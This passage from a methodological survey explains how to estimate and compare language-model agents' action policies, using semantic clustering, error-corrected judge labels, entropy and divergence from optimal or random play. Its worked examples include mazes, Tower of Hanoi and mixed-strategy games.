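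A lenient parser, which searches the agent's sentence for the name of a move, may find more than one. Taking the first name misreads "Right is blocked, so I'll go up", while taking the last misreads "I'll go up, since there's a wall to the right". Such rules are easy to inspect and give the same result every time, but this consistency makes their errors systematic. If the agent mentions the wall mostly when it goes up, the rule will underestimate the probability of UP and overestimate that of RIGHT, however many samples are taken. Researchers therefore need to read some of the answers the rule accepted, as well as the unparseable ones.

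Shell commands and function calls have a grammar, so a program can parse them and remove differences of form. For example, book(city="Paris", nights=2) and book(nights=2, city='Paris') differ in argument order and quotation marks but have the same parsed structure. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested this grouping in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* with eight models, taking ten samples per request at temperature 1. They computed the entropy over groups of equivalent calls and measured how well it separated requests the model got wrong from those it got right. Grouping by parsed structure did better than exact matching on eight of ten test sets.

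The gain was small, from 0.72 to 0.74 on the combined tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The evidence is also indirect, because the grouping that best predicts errors need not be the one that best describes what the agent does. A grammar also cannot match a booking for two nights with the same request written as a departure date two days after arrival.

### Clustering by meaning

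Messages to another player have no such grammar. Researchers usually group them by meaning, using a method that *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced to detect when a language model is unsure of an answer. The method samples several answers to one question and compares them in pairs. For each pair, a smaller model judges whether one answer entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers are grouped together only if each entails the other. "I'll cooperate this round and the next" entails "I'll cooperate this round", but not the reverse, so these messages count as different actions.

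Semantic entropy is the entropy over the resulting groups. The original version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the texts in it. A simpler version, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls cluster-assignment entropy, uses the share of samples in each group. When the samples come from a fixed state, cluster-assignment entropy is exactly the entropy of the sampled policy, with each group treated as one action.

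In a manual check of 300 answers, the entailment test in *Semantic Uncertainty* was right 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. Those were factual questions, though, and longer answers are harder to compare. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which the test treats two correct descriptions of heating ice as different because they present the information in a different order. Messages in a game are also difficult to compare, since some, such as "Shall we both cooperate?", are questions and entail nothing in the ordinary sense. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of messages. A hundred messages form 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 9,900 comparisons.

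Another approach, which takes less compute, converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and merges texts that lie within a chosen distance. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), a small distance groups only texts that agree closely in meaning, while a larger one groups texts by broad theme. The researcher's choice of distance therefore determines the number of actions. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies semantic entropy to groups of cooperating agents and warns that the threshold and the choice of entailment model can change the results significantly. It set its own thresholds by trial and error because there was no obvious rule for choosing them.

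*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groupings by a large language model, an entailment model and embeddings with a person's grouping of the same answers. None of the three methods scored best on every measure.

For agents, clustering by entailment works best when the output is an answer in prose. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) clusters a web-search agent's repeated answers to the same question and uses their entropy to measure the agent's uncertainty. But Ye and colleagues found that entailment did much worse than plain string matching on function calls, which they attribute to entailment being the wrong notion of sameness for structured output.

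Clusters can also group text by something other than the meaning a researcher has in mind. In the key-and-door grid, Okcu and colleagues grouped sentences from the reasoning traces into 12 clusters by the model's internal activations. They compared the clusters with labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the board or solving the problem. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the match scored 0.131, so they numbered the clusters instead of naming them. A researcher who had named each cluster after reading a few examples could easily have reported a policy over categories that the clusters did not match.

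### Grouping by effect

Two commands can also count as the same action if they change the environment in the same way. To test this, the researcher restores an identical copy of the environment before each command, runs the command and compares the results. This catches equivalences that comparing the texts would miss. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while identical calls may return different results once the environment has changed. Restoring the copy prevents identical calls from returning different results, unless the environment is itself random. In a random environment, such as one where an agent may slip on ice, each command has to run many times before its effects can be compared with another's.

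Grouping actions by their effects can merge ones that a researcher wants to keep apart. In the bottom-left cell of the small grid, DOWN and LEFT both run into a wall, so they would count as one action. Trying to delete a missing folder and listing the files both change nothing, but only the attempted deletion would worry a safety researcher. The comparison also misses any effect the researcher doesn't record. If only the files are recorded, two commands that leave the same files would count as one action even if one of them also sent an email.

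The effect of a message is what the partner does next. If the partner is another language model, its reply is also random, so comparing ten messages by sampling 100 replies to each takes 1,000 calls, and the resulting groups apply only to that partner. Lin and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy over actions needs a task-specific definition of when two actions are the same. In web browsing, for instance, whether two clicks are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do.

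### Counting states described in varied wording

Counting can fail badly without a grouping, as an experiment on states instead of actions shows. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measures how much an agent's actions influence where it ends up. This measure, called empowerment, is the information the present action gives about a later state, given the present state. If LEFT always leads to one place and RIGHT to another, and the agent chooses them equally often, the action gives one bit of information.

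Direct estimation counts how often each action in each state leads to each later state. Suppose the log records two visits to the same cell, one followed by LEFT and the other by RIGHT, but the cell's description is worded differently each time. A program that compares strings treats the visits as two states with one action each. Because the action never varies within either state, it carries no information, and the estimate is zero bits instead of one.

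The researchers tested this on a five-by-five Gridworld with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. A small language model described each state in varied language. The researchers compared direct estimation with a learned estimator, which turns the descriptions into embeddings and trains them to distinguish between states that really followed and states drawn at random from other games. Descriptions of the same state can then end up with similar embeddings without anyone listing the equivalent wordings. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in bits, measured against direct estimation from the true states.

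| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Learned estimator, fixed format | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| Learned estimator, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Direct estimation, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

When the wording varied, direct estimation had about six times the error of the learned estimator in Gridworld and more than three times in the Tower of Hanoi. The learned estimator's error stayed near its fixed-format baseline in both.

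The Gridworld result is convincing, but the Tower of Hanoi result is doubtful. In an appendix, the learned estimator's average for the puzzle drops from 0.223 bits with the fixed format to 0.025 with varied wording, against a true value of 0.295. That error of 0.27 bits is inconsistent with a root-mean-square error of 0.127, unless the two figures weight the states differently. The rewritten descriptions may be partly responsible. One listed the four disks on a rod as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first", which loses the state, so no method could recover it from that description.

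### Correcting for a judge's errors

A second language model can sort messages into categories that the researcher describes in words, such as "offer", "threat" and "other". This judge can handle phrasings that no rule anticipates, but its mistakes bias the estimated share of each category. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's messages are threats, and the judge labels 10 per cent of threats as harmless and 10 per cent of harmless messages as threats. Of 1,000 messages, 50 are threats, and the judge labels 45 of them correctly. It also labels 95 of the 950 harmless messages as threats. The total is 140 reported threats, or 14 per cent of messages, nearly three times the true share.

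In general, let p be the true share, Se the judge's sensitivity (the probability that it recognises a threat) and Sp its specificity (the probability that it recognises a harmless message). The reported share r is then, on average,

r = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (r + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

If a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity assigns 14 per cent of samples to a category, the category's estimated true share is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. This formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that an imperfect judge overstates rare categories and understates common ones. With this judge, an agent that always makes offers would appear to make them 90 per cent of the time, so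 the judge's errors could be mistaken for randomness in the agent.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false alarms matter far more than misses when an action is rare. Halving the false alarms in the example lowers the reported share from 14 to about 9 per cent, while halving the misses raises it slightly. With more than two categories, the researcher needs a table of how often the judge gives each label to each true category. The table and the reported shares give a set of linear equations, which the researcher can solve for the true shares as long as the judge can tell the categories apart.

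People have to label some messages to establish the judge's error rates, and that adds uncertainty. With n judged messages, m₁ hand-labelled threats and m₀ hand-labelled harmless messages, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

With 385 judged messages and 100 hand-labelled ones of each kind, the standard error is 0.042 and the margin about 0.08, so the corrected share is anywhere from 0 to 13 per cent. Even an unlimited number of judged messages would only reduce the margin to 0.07. Reading 200 randomly chosen messages by hand instead of using a judge would give a margin of 0.03.

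A judge of this quality is therefore worth using only when one set of hand labels serves many decision states. That requires the judge's error rates to be the same in every state, and they may differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, which was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. A small value magnifies every error, and in one comparison that used shared error rates, the correction confidently ranked the worse model first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, but the hand-labelled pairs included none in which people had written both comments. The paper acknowledges that applying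 the same error rates to those pairs is an untested assumption. In fixed-state sampling, the hand-labelled messages should come from the same agent and from every kind of state in the study, including those after a betrayal.

The correction cannot make up for a judge that misses most cases. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) found about a fifth of the faults in conversations with transaction agents and reported none in one test. A count of zero sets no upper limit on the true share unless the judge's sensitivity is known. With a known sensitivity of 0.2, finding no threats in 385 messages still allows a true share of up to about 4 per cent, five times the limit for a perfect judge.

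### Choosing a grouping and reporting several

The rules of a board game define what counts as a move, but a researcher has to decide when two messages count as the same action, and that choice can determine the result. If three of the ten messages from the beginning make the offer conditional and six contain the word "cooperate", the ten might give the following policies, depending on how the researcher groups them.

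| Grouping | Sampled policy | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | ten messages, 10% each | 2.30 |
| Offer or no offer | offer 100% | 0 |
| Type of offer | unconditional 70%, conditional 30% | 0.61 |
| Effect on a partner program that searches for "cooperate" | word present 60%, word absent 40% | 0.67 |

All four are correct descriptions of the same ten texts. The last is the right one for predicting play against that program, while the type of offer is useful for finding out whether the agent makes its cooperation depend on its partner's. A coarse grouping can hide a change that a finer one reveals. For example, if the agent still makes an offer every time after a betrayal, but 80 per cent of the offers are now conditional, the policy over "offer or no offer" is unchanged.

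A researcher who tries several groupings and reports the one with the clearest difference will find differences that don't exist. The researcher can avoid this by writing the categories from pilot messages, fixing them before collecting the main sample, and keeping an "other" category for messages that fit none of them. Two people can then sort the same hundred messages without knowing which state each came from. If they often disagree, the categories are too vague for a judge as well.

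It is best to label each message at the finest useful level, because the probabilities of fine categories can be added to get the probability of a broad one but can't be recovered from that total. The report can then give results for the main grouping, chosen in advance, and for one finer and one coarser grouping. If the agent threatens more often after a betrayal under all three, the finding does not depend on how the researcher grouped the messages. If the difference appears under only one, the report should describe it as a difference in that category, such as "more conditional offers", rather than a general change in how the agent communicates.

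## Comparing a sampled policy with optimal and random play

A sampled policy shows what the agent does. To judge whether it plays well, the researcher needs to compare that policy with a known reference policy. One common reference is optimal play, which a search program can compute for every state in small puzzles and board games. The other is uniformly random play, which gives every legal move the same probability.

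### Three measures

The share of optimal moves, often called accuracy, is the total probability that the agent gives to the best moves. Entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its choices, whether or not they are good. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole distribution with a reference. For an agent's policy P and a reference Q, let M be the average of the two, move by move. Then

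JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the moves and a move with probability zero adds nothing to its sum. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Entropies are in bits here too, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats.

Suppose a state has three legal moves, only the first is optimal, and the agent plays them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reference probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, so M, the average of the two distributions, is 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The agent's sum is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 log₂ 2 + 0.1 log₂ 2 = 0.151, and the reference's sum is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322. The divergence is the average of these two sums, 0.24.

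Each bad move adds its own probability times log₂ 2, which is 1, so it makes no difference how the agent divides its errors. An agent that plays 0.6, 0.4 and 0 also scores 0.24, although its entropy is 0.97 bits instead of 1.30. If p is the probability of the single optimal move, the formula reduces to

JSD = 1 + ½ p log₂ p − ½ (1 + p) log₂(1 + p).

In such a state, divergence from optimal play is just accuracy on another scale.

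### Equally good moves

When two moves are equally good, an agent that never makes a mistake can diverge more from the optimal reference than one that does. The usual reference gives each of the two moves a probability of 0.5. If the agent always plays the first, M is 0.75 and 0.25. The agent's sum is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415, the reference's sum is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208, and the divergence is 0.31. An agent that plays the two good moves with probability 0.4 each and a bad move with probability 0.2 makes a mistake one time in five, but its divergence is only 0.11.

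| Best moves | Agent's policy | Share optimal | Entropy | Divergence from optimal | Divergence from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| first | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| first | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| first and second | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| first and second | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.19 |
| first and second | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

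The two causes of divergence can be separated exactly. With p set to the total probability of all the best moves, the short formula above gives the divergence due to mistakes, which is also the smallest divergence between the agent and any optimal policy. The rest comes from an uneven split among equally good moves. For the agent that errs one time in five, the formula gives 0.11, which is the entire divergence. For the faultless agent it gives 0, so the entire 0.31 comes from the uneven split. If a study reports only the total, readers can't tell whether the agent makes mistakes or just favors some of the best moves over others.

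As the last column shows, with three legal moves, every agent that always makes the same move is 0.46 away from random play, whether that move is the best or the worst. Distance from random play therefore measures how concentrated an agent's choices are, not its skill. Random play is more useful as a baseline for accuracy. If c is the share of legal moves that are optimal, a random player has an accuracy of c, and the rescaled score (accuracy − c)/(1 − c) is 0 for random play and 1 for perfect play.

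### Grids of increasing difficulty

Arghal and colleagues (ICML 2026) applied all three measures to gpt-oss-20b. They used text grids of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cells a side and six wall densities, from an open room (0) to a maze with no circular paths (1). For each of the 30 combinations they generated ten grids, and the agent played each grid ten times, for a total of 3,000 games. They sampled the model at a temperature of 0.7. They set reasoning effort to low because the model otherwise failed to finish its reasoning on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. Each prompt showed the current grid without any history. A game ended when the agent reached the goal or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required. They computed the optimal moves with A*, a standard search algorithm.

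Accuracy fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. It fell further with wall density:

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves, per cent | 100 | 94.5 | 88.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 66.6 |

Entropy and divergence from optimal play rose, though both estimates are subject to the small-sample bias described earlier. Accuracy also fell steadily with distance from the goal up to about 20 steps, after which the estimates became noisy.

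Correcting for chance makes this fall larger, even though random play scores higher in the open room. Two of the four moves are optimal from most cells there, so a random player would score close to 0.5. In a maze with no circular paths, only one route leads to the goal, so a random player scores 0.25. After the correction, the open-room score stays at 1, while the maze score drops from 0.666 to (0.666 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.55.

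The divergence figures are harder to compare across densities because divergence has different causes in open rooms and mazes. In the open rooms the agent made no mistakes, so all its divergence came from uneven splits between equally good moves and from cells with few visits. The mazes had no equally good moves, so all the divergence there came from mistakes. An agent that errs one time in three in every cell of a maze scores 0.19, which is less than a faultless agent can score in an open room if it always picks the same one of several equally good moves. Reporting the divergence from mistakes separately from the rest would have made the comparison clear.

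The rise in entropy provides information that accuracy does not. An agent that made the same wrong move every time in a third of the cells could still have zero entropy. Higher entropy on the harder grids indicates that the agent's choices varied from game to game, so it probably didn't repeat at least some of its mistakes every time.

Win rates would have exaggerated the effect of difficulty. On a grid, every step to a neighbouring cell changes the distance to the goal by exactly one. If the shortest route has L steps and the agent takes e steps in the wrong direction, it needs L + 2e steps, so e can be at most L/4 under the limit of 1.5L. An agent whose only mistakes are such steps must therefore choose an optimal move at least five times in six to arrive in time, and if it falls slightly below that level it fails, however close it came.

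Arghal and colleagues compared the original grids with rotated, reflected and otherwise transformed versions using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired grids by size and checks whether gains or losses tend to rank higher. No difference in accuracy was significant (p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.84), and the effect sizes ranged from 0.016 for rotation to 0.109 for swapping start and goal. The small effect sizes are more reassuring than the p-values, because a test can miss a real difference when the results are noisy.

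### A key with no door

Comparing an agent's moves with optimal play can also show what distracts it. Arghal and colleagues added a key and a locked door to some grids. When the door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 games. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of games, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

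Only about 2.8 per cent of the agent's moves on these grids were non-optimal, so the 75 per cent of those that went towards the key made up about 2 per cent of all moves. Chance also explains a good part of the 75 per cent. Every step takes the agent either nearer to the key or farther from it, so an agent whose errors had nothing to do with the key would still move towards it in roughly half of them, and in more if the key lay in the opposite direction from the goal. The right baseline is the agent's behaviour on the same grid without the key.

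A third layout had such a control. It had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a key on it, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of games. With 100 games, the interval runs from about 58 to 76 per cent, which excludes an even split. But an agent that prefers one direction may not split evenly without a key either, so the comparison needs the share of control games in which the agent took the same route. Arghal and colleagues also report that the key lowered the agent's success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. If the games are independent, that 4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be noise.

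They attribute the attraction to the model having learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. This is plausible, but the prompt could also be the cause, because it explains at length how keys and doors work, even on grids with no door. Fixed-state sampling could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would pick cells where every optimal move leads away from the key and make 385 calls from each with three prompts: the original, one with an open cell in place of the key, and one that keeps the key but drops the text about how keys and doors work. If the last two gave the same move frequencies and only the original drew the agent toward the key, that text would be the cause.

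### How reasoning narrows the choice

Tic-tac-toe positions often have several equally good moves, so the game is useful for testing whether an agent uses all of them. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used the ordinary game and three variants with 12, 15 and 25 cells. They sampled from fixed states in the strict sense, giving the model only the current position and drawing eight samples from each of 200 positions per game. They excluded positions in which every legal move was optimal, since an agent cannot make a mistake there.

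They tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and two versions they had trained further on the games. Each played with and without a reasoning trace, on positions from the training data and on new ones, which gives 24 comparisons. Reasoning lowered the entropy in 21 of them, and in the other three the agent was almost deterministic either way. Accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Using only eight samples per position probably hides part of the effect, because small samples lower the estimated entropy most for agents that spread their moves widely.

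An agent that gets better should lose some entropy, since it stops making bad moves. To find out how much loss is unavoidable, Sha and colleagues calculate the highest entropy that a given accuracy allows. In a state with n legal moves, k of them optimal, an agent with accuracy p has the highest entropy if it spreads p evenly over the optimal moves and 1 − p evenly over the others:

H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

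where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For the agent that played 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with one optimal move, the ceiling is 0.97 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.37 bits, and its actual entropy of 1.30 is close to it. An agent that always plays one of two equally good moves has a ceiling of 1 bit and an entropy of 0. It has lost a full bit that its accuracy didn't require it to lose.

Many of the trained agents fell well below the ceiling early in training, before they had become accurate. A ceiling curve drawn by using the average accuracy p for every position is too low. Suppose one position has one optimal move out of four and another has three out of four. A random player has an average accuracy of 0.5 and an average entropy of 2 bits, but the formula with p = 0.5 in both positions gives only 1.79 bits. The finding still holds, since an agent below a ceiling that is too low is also below the correct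 one.

Much of the narrowing comes from the training data. When Sha and colleagues trained the model on a single best move per position, it learned to repeat one move almost every time. Training on all the best moves preserved more variety and, with reasoning, gave similar accuracy on the training positions. How an agent chooses among equally good moves can therefore depend on its training examples, which is another reason to separate that part of the divergence from mistakes.

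### Tower of Hanoi

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from divergence figures. It uses the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three rods to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks there are 3ⁿ arrangements, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.

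Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 first had to write out the whole solution in one answer, and success dropped to nearly zero once there were enough disks. The models may have lost track of where the disks were, so Su and colleagues built an interface that tracked them. The agent made one move at a time through a tool call, and the program blocked illegal moves and returned the new arrangement. With this interface, success collapsed with fewer disks than before, and the agents often got stuck in loops.

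To compare the agents' play with a reference, Su and colleagues estimated the joint frequency N(s, a)/N, where N is the number of recorded moves and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent made move a in state s. A policy in the usual sense is N(s, a)/N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The joint frequency also depends on how often the agent visits each state. They then pooled all states with three legal moves into one distribution, so each puzzle size has a single divergence from each reference. They left out the three states in which all disks sit on one rod and only two moves are legal.

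With more disks, the pooled distribution moved away from both optimal and random play. Su and colleagues infer that the models were executing fixed patterns, rather than reasoning well or exploring, and that these patterns suited the small puzzles but failed on the large ones.

### Fixed patterns or reasoning

The two divergences can't support that inference, even if the estimates are exact. Every arrangement has only one shortest route to the finished tower, so each state has a single optimal move. Divergence from optimal play therefore reflects how often the agent chose wrongly, and divergence from random play reflects how consistently it chose the same move. Both would also rise if the agent reasoned carefully from a mistaken idea. A perfect player makes the same move every time in a given state, so consistent choices are not evidence against reasoning.

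In the joint estimate, the divergence from optimal play can be above zero even when the agent plays perfectly. For example, if the agent visits one state eight times and another twice, but the reference gives both states equal weight, the divergence is 0.07. Weighting the reference by the agent's own visits removes this error, but if an agent gets caught in a loop, the estimate then counts the same few bad decisions repeatedly.

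The effect can be much larger for random play. Su and colleagues restricted the optimal policy to states that the model had visited, to make puzzle sizes comparable, but they describe no such restriction for the random policy. If the random reference covers every state with three legal moves, an agent that solves the puzzle perfectly has a divergence from random play of 0.79 with three disks and 0.95 with eight. The divergence rises because the agent visits 6 of 24 such states with three disks but only 254 of 6,558 with eight, so a larger share of the reference lies in states it never enters.

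Su and colleagues also report more direct evidence from an agent that returned to an arrangement with eight disks. It repeated an earlier continuation about 40 per cent of the time, and they describe this behaviour as deterministic. A fairly random agent can repeat itself about as often. If it makes its most likely move with probability 0.85 in every state and one other move with probability 0.15, two visits lead to the same move with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and to the same three moves with probability 0.745³, or 0.41.

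The prompt also contained the full history of moves, so when the agent returned to an arrangement, it faced a new decision state. It may have copied its earlier moves from that history instead of following a fixed rule for the arrangement. Su and colleagues consider the repetition worse given the history, which showed the agent that those moves had led back to where it started. That is a fair criticism of the agent's play, but it doesn't show what caused the repetition.

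Su and colleagues ran no repeated trials, and they acknowledge that their results may be sensitive to chance. A small additional experiment would save the prompts from a first and a second visit to the same arrangement and sample each 100 times. If the favourite move has a frequency near 0.98 in both, the agent has a fixed preference. If the frequency is 0.60 on the first visit and 0.98 on the second, the history is causing the repetition.

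What stands is that these two agents failed at larger puzzles, that the interface didn't rescue them, and that they went round in circles.

### Newer results on the same puzzle

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 are no longer frontier models, and later work got different results for play from single states. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) asked for one step per call, showed the model only the current arrangement, and sampled each step of the solution 25 times. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 per cent at any step. The prompt explained the winning strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry it out, and 25 samples without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of up to 13 per cent. But the errors were spread thinly over the steps, and there was no sign of a state in which the model consistently chose a wrong move.

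Small errors are enough to ruin a long solution. A 12-disk solution takes 4,095 moves, and an agent that errs on average once in a thousand moves would complete it without an error in less than 2 per cent of attempts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks randomly relabelled so that a memorised solution would not help. It found that accuracy collapsed as expected if small random errors accumulated. A good fit to a curve doesn't rule out other causes, but the collapse alone is not evidence of fixed patterns.

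If errors are random, voting removes nearly all of them. With an 8 per cent error rate at each of the 4,095 steps and independent errors, a majority of 15 answers would be wrong about six times in a million, which gives an expected 0.03 wrong moves over the whole solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used one step per call, voting and a filter for suspicious answers to complete the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million steps. Neither this result nor the error rates of Pushkin and Abbé isolates the effect of the move history, because the newer experiments also differ from the older one in model and prompt.

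Errors do repeat across samples in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces have to change places. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got nearly every step right but failed at the hardest one in half of its samples. When it started two or three steps earlier and wrote out the steps in between, it got that step right every time, so even this weakness came from the decision state, not the position. The errors in this puzzle were mostly in writing down the new board, and the chosen move was often correct, so a parser that read only the move would have missed them.

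An average over states hides a weakness of this kind. The solution with 15 pieces a side has 255 steps. If an agent were perfect at 254 of them and right half the time at the remaining one, its average accuracy would be 99.8 per cent, but half of its attempts would contain an error. Listing the worst states beside the average would show the weakness and takes no extra calls.

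## Games in which the right policy is random

In rock-paper-scissors, the right policy is a set of probabilities for the moves, because an opponent who can predict the agent's choice can beat it. A single move is therefore almost no evidence of whether the agent follows this policy. In a maze or the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, every state has at least one best move, and an agent that always makes one plays perfectly.

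### Mixed strategies and exploitability

Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a probability distribution over choices a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability p, an opponent who always shows tails gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points a round on average, and one who always shows heads gains 1 − 2p. An opponent who knows p picks the better of the two and gains |2p − 1|, which is zero only at p = 0.5.

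When both players show heads half the time, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) explains that John Nash proved every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium. In some games, it exists only in mixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players play each move one third of the time at equilibrium.

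The share of optimal moves is useless as a measure in these games. In matching pennies, heads and tails both earn zero on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, so an agent that always shows heads makes only optimal moves. An uneven split between equally good moves does no harm in a maze, but in matching pennies an opponent can exploit it. A better measure is exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent can earn on average by knowing the agent's probabilities.

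In an early example, *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024), a small Mistral model correctly described the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. Over 1,000 calls with different seeds, it then played rock 51.6 per cent of the time, scissors 48.4 per cent and paper never. An opponent who always played rock against this policy would gain 0.48 points a round and never lose, because rock ties with rock and beats scissors. Always playing paper, which beats the model's most frequent move, would gain only 0.03 points a round, because it would win 51.6 per cent of rounds and lose 48.4 per cent.

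Telling the model to play the equilibrium made its play worse. It chose scissors 74.6 per cent of the time, paper 18.7 per cent and rock 6.7 per cent, so an opponent who always played rock would have gained an average of 0.56 per round.

### An attacker who knows the frequencies

In the four-server inspection task of Gu and colleagues, an attacker also picks one server. The attack fails if the agent is inspecting that server and succeeds otherwise. An attacker who knows the agent's probabilities picks the least protected server and succeeds with probability

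1 − min p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the agent inspects server i. The smallest of four probabilities cannot exceed one quarter, so the best policy is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker to 75 per cent. The agent didn't have to work this out. The prompt told it to select each server with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit it.

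Over 1,024 independent calls, the attacker's success rate was 96.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a model inspected the servers equally often, each server would get about 256 inspections. Gemini 3 Flash inspected its least protected server about 35 times, and the other two models each inspected theirs about once.

These rates are slightly too high because the same calls are used both to pick the attacker's target and to measure how often the attack succeeds. Even a perfectly random agent would, by chance, inspect one server a little less than the others. It would appear to allow about 76.6 per cent of attacks with 1,024 calls, and about 80 per cent with 100. Using half the calls to choose the target and the other half to measure success removes this bias. The bias is far too small to explain the Gemini agents' poor results.

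Gu and colleagues also asked models for random digits, random numbers between 0 and 1, and draws from a normal distribution. For the digits they used the chi-square test, which adds up (O − E)²/E over the ten digits, where O is the number of times a digit appeared and E is the expected number. For the other two they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. Two Qwen3 models and two Gemini models failed all three tests, with every p-value below 10⁻⁴¹.

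Such a p-value shows that a bias exists, but not how large it is. For a given bias, the chi-square statistic grows with the number of calls, so a larger sample gives a smaller p-value even though the agent is no worse. The attacker's success rate is more informative because it measures the damage the bias does.

### Option order

Some of the bias comes from the order of the options. When Gu and colleagues asked the model to choose randomly from "left, right, up, down, fire", it tended to choose "up". With the order "up, down, left, right, fire", it tended to choose "left" and "right". In both lists, the third option was among those it tended to choose.

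When the right policy is uniform, shuffling the options removes the effect of a model's preference for a position. Suppose a model always picks the third of four servers on a list. If the surrounding program randomly shuffles the list before every call, the agent inspects each server with probability 1/4, and an attacker who cannot see the list learns nothing useful. All the randomness comes from the program, which is part of the agent.

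A preference for the first-listed action can mislead an experimenter who pools replies across prompts with different orderings. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models on matching pennies and listed each action first in half of the prompts. In the version with symmetric prizes, Gemma 4 as the matcher chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Its pooled share for each action was therefore exactly 50 per cent, the equilibrium share, although it never varied its choice under any one prompt. The three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) chose the first-listed action in at least 348 of 360 replies. An experimenter who looked only at pooled frequencies would have concluded that all of these models mixed almost perfectly.

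### Temperature and training

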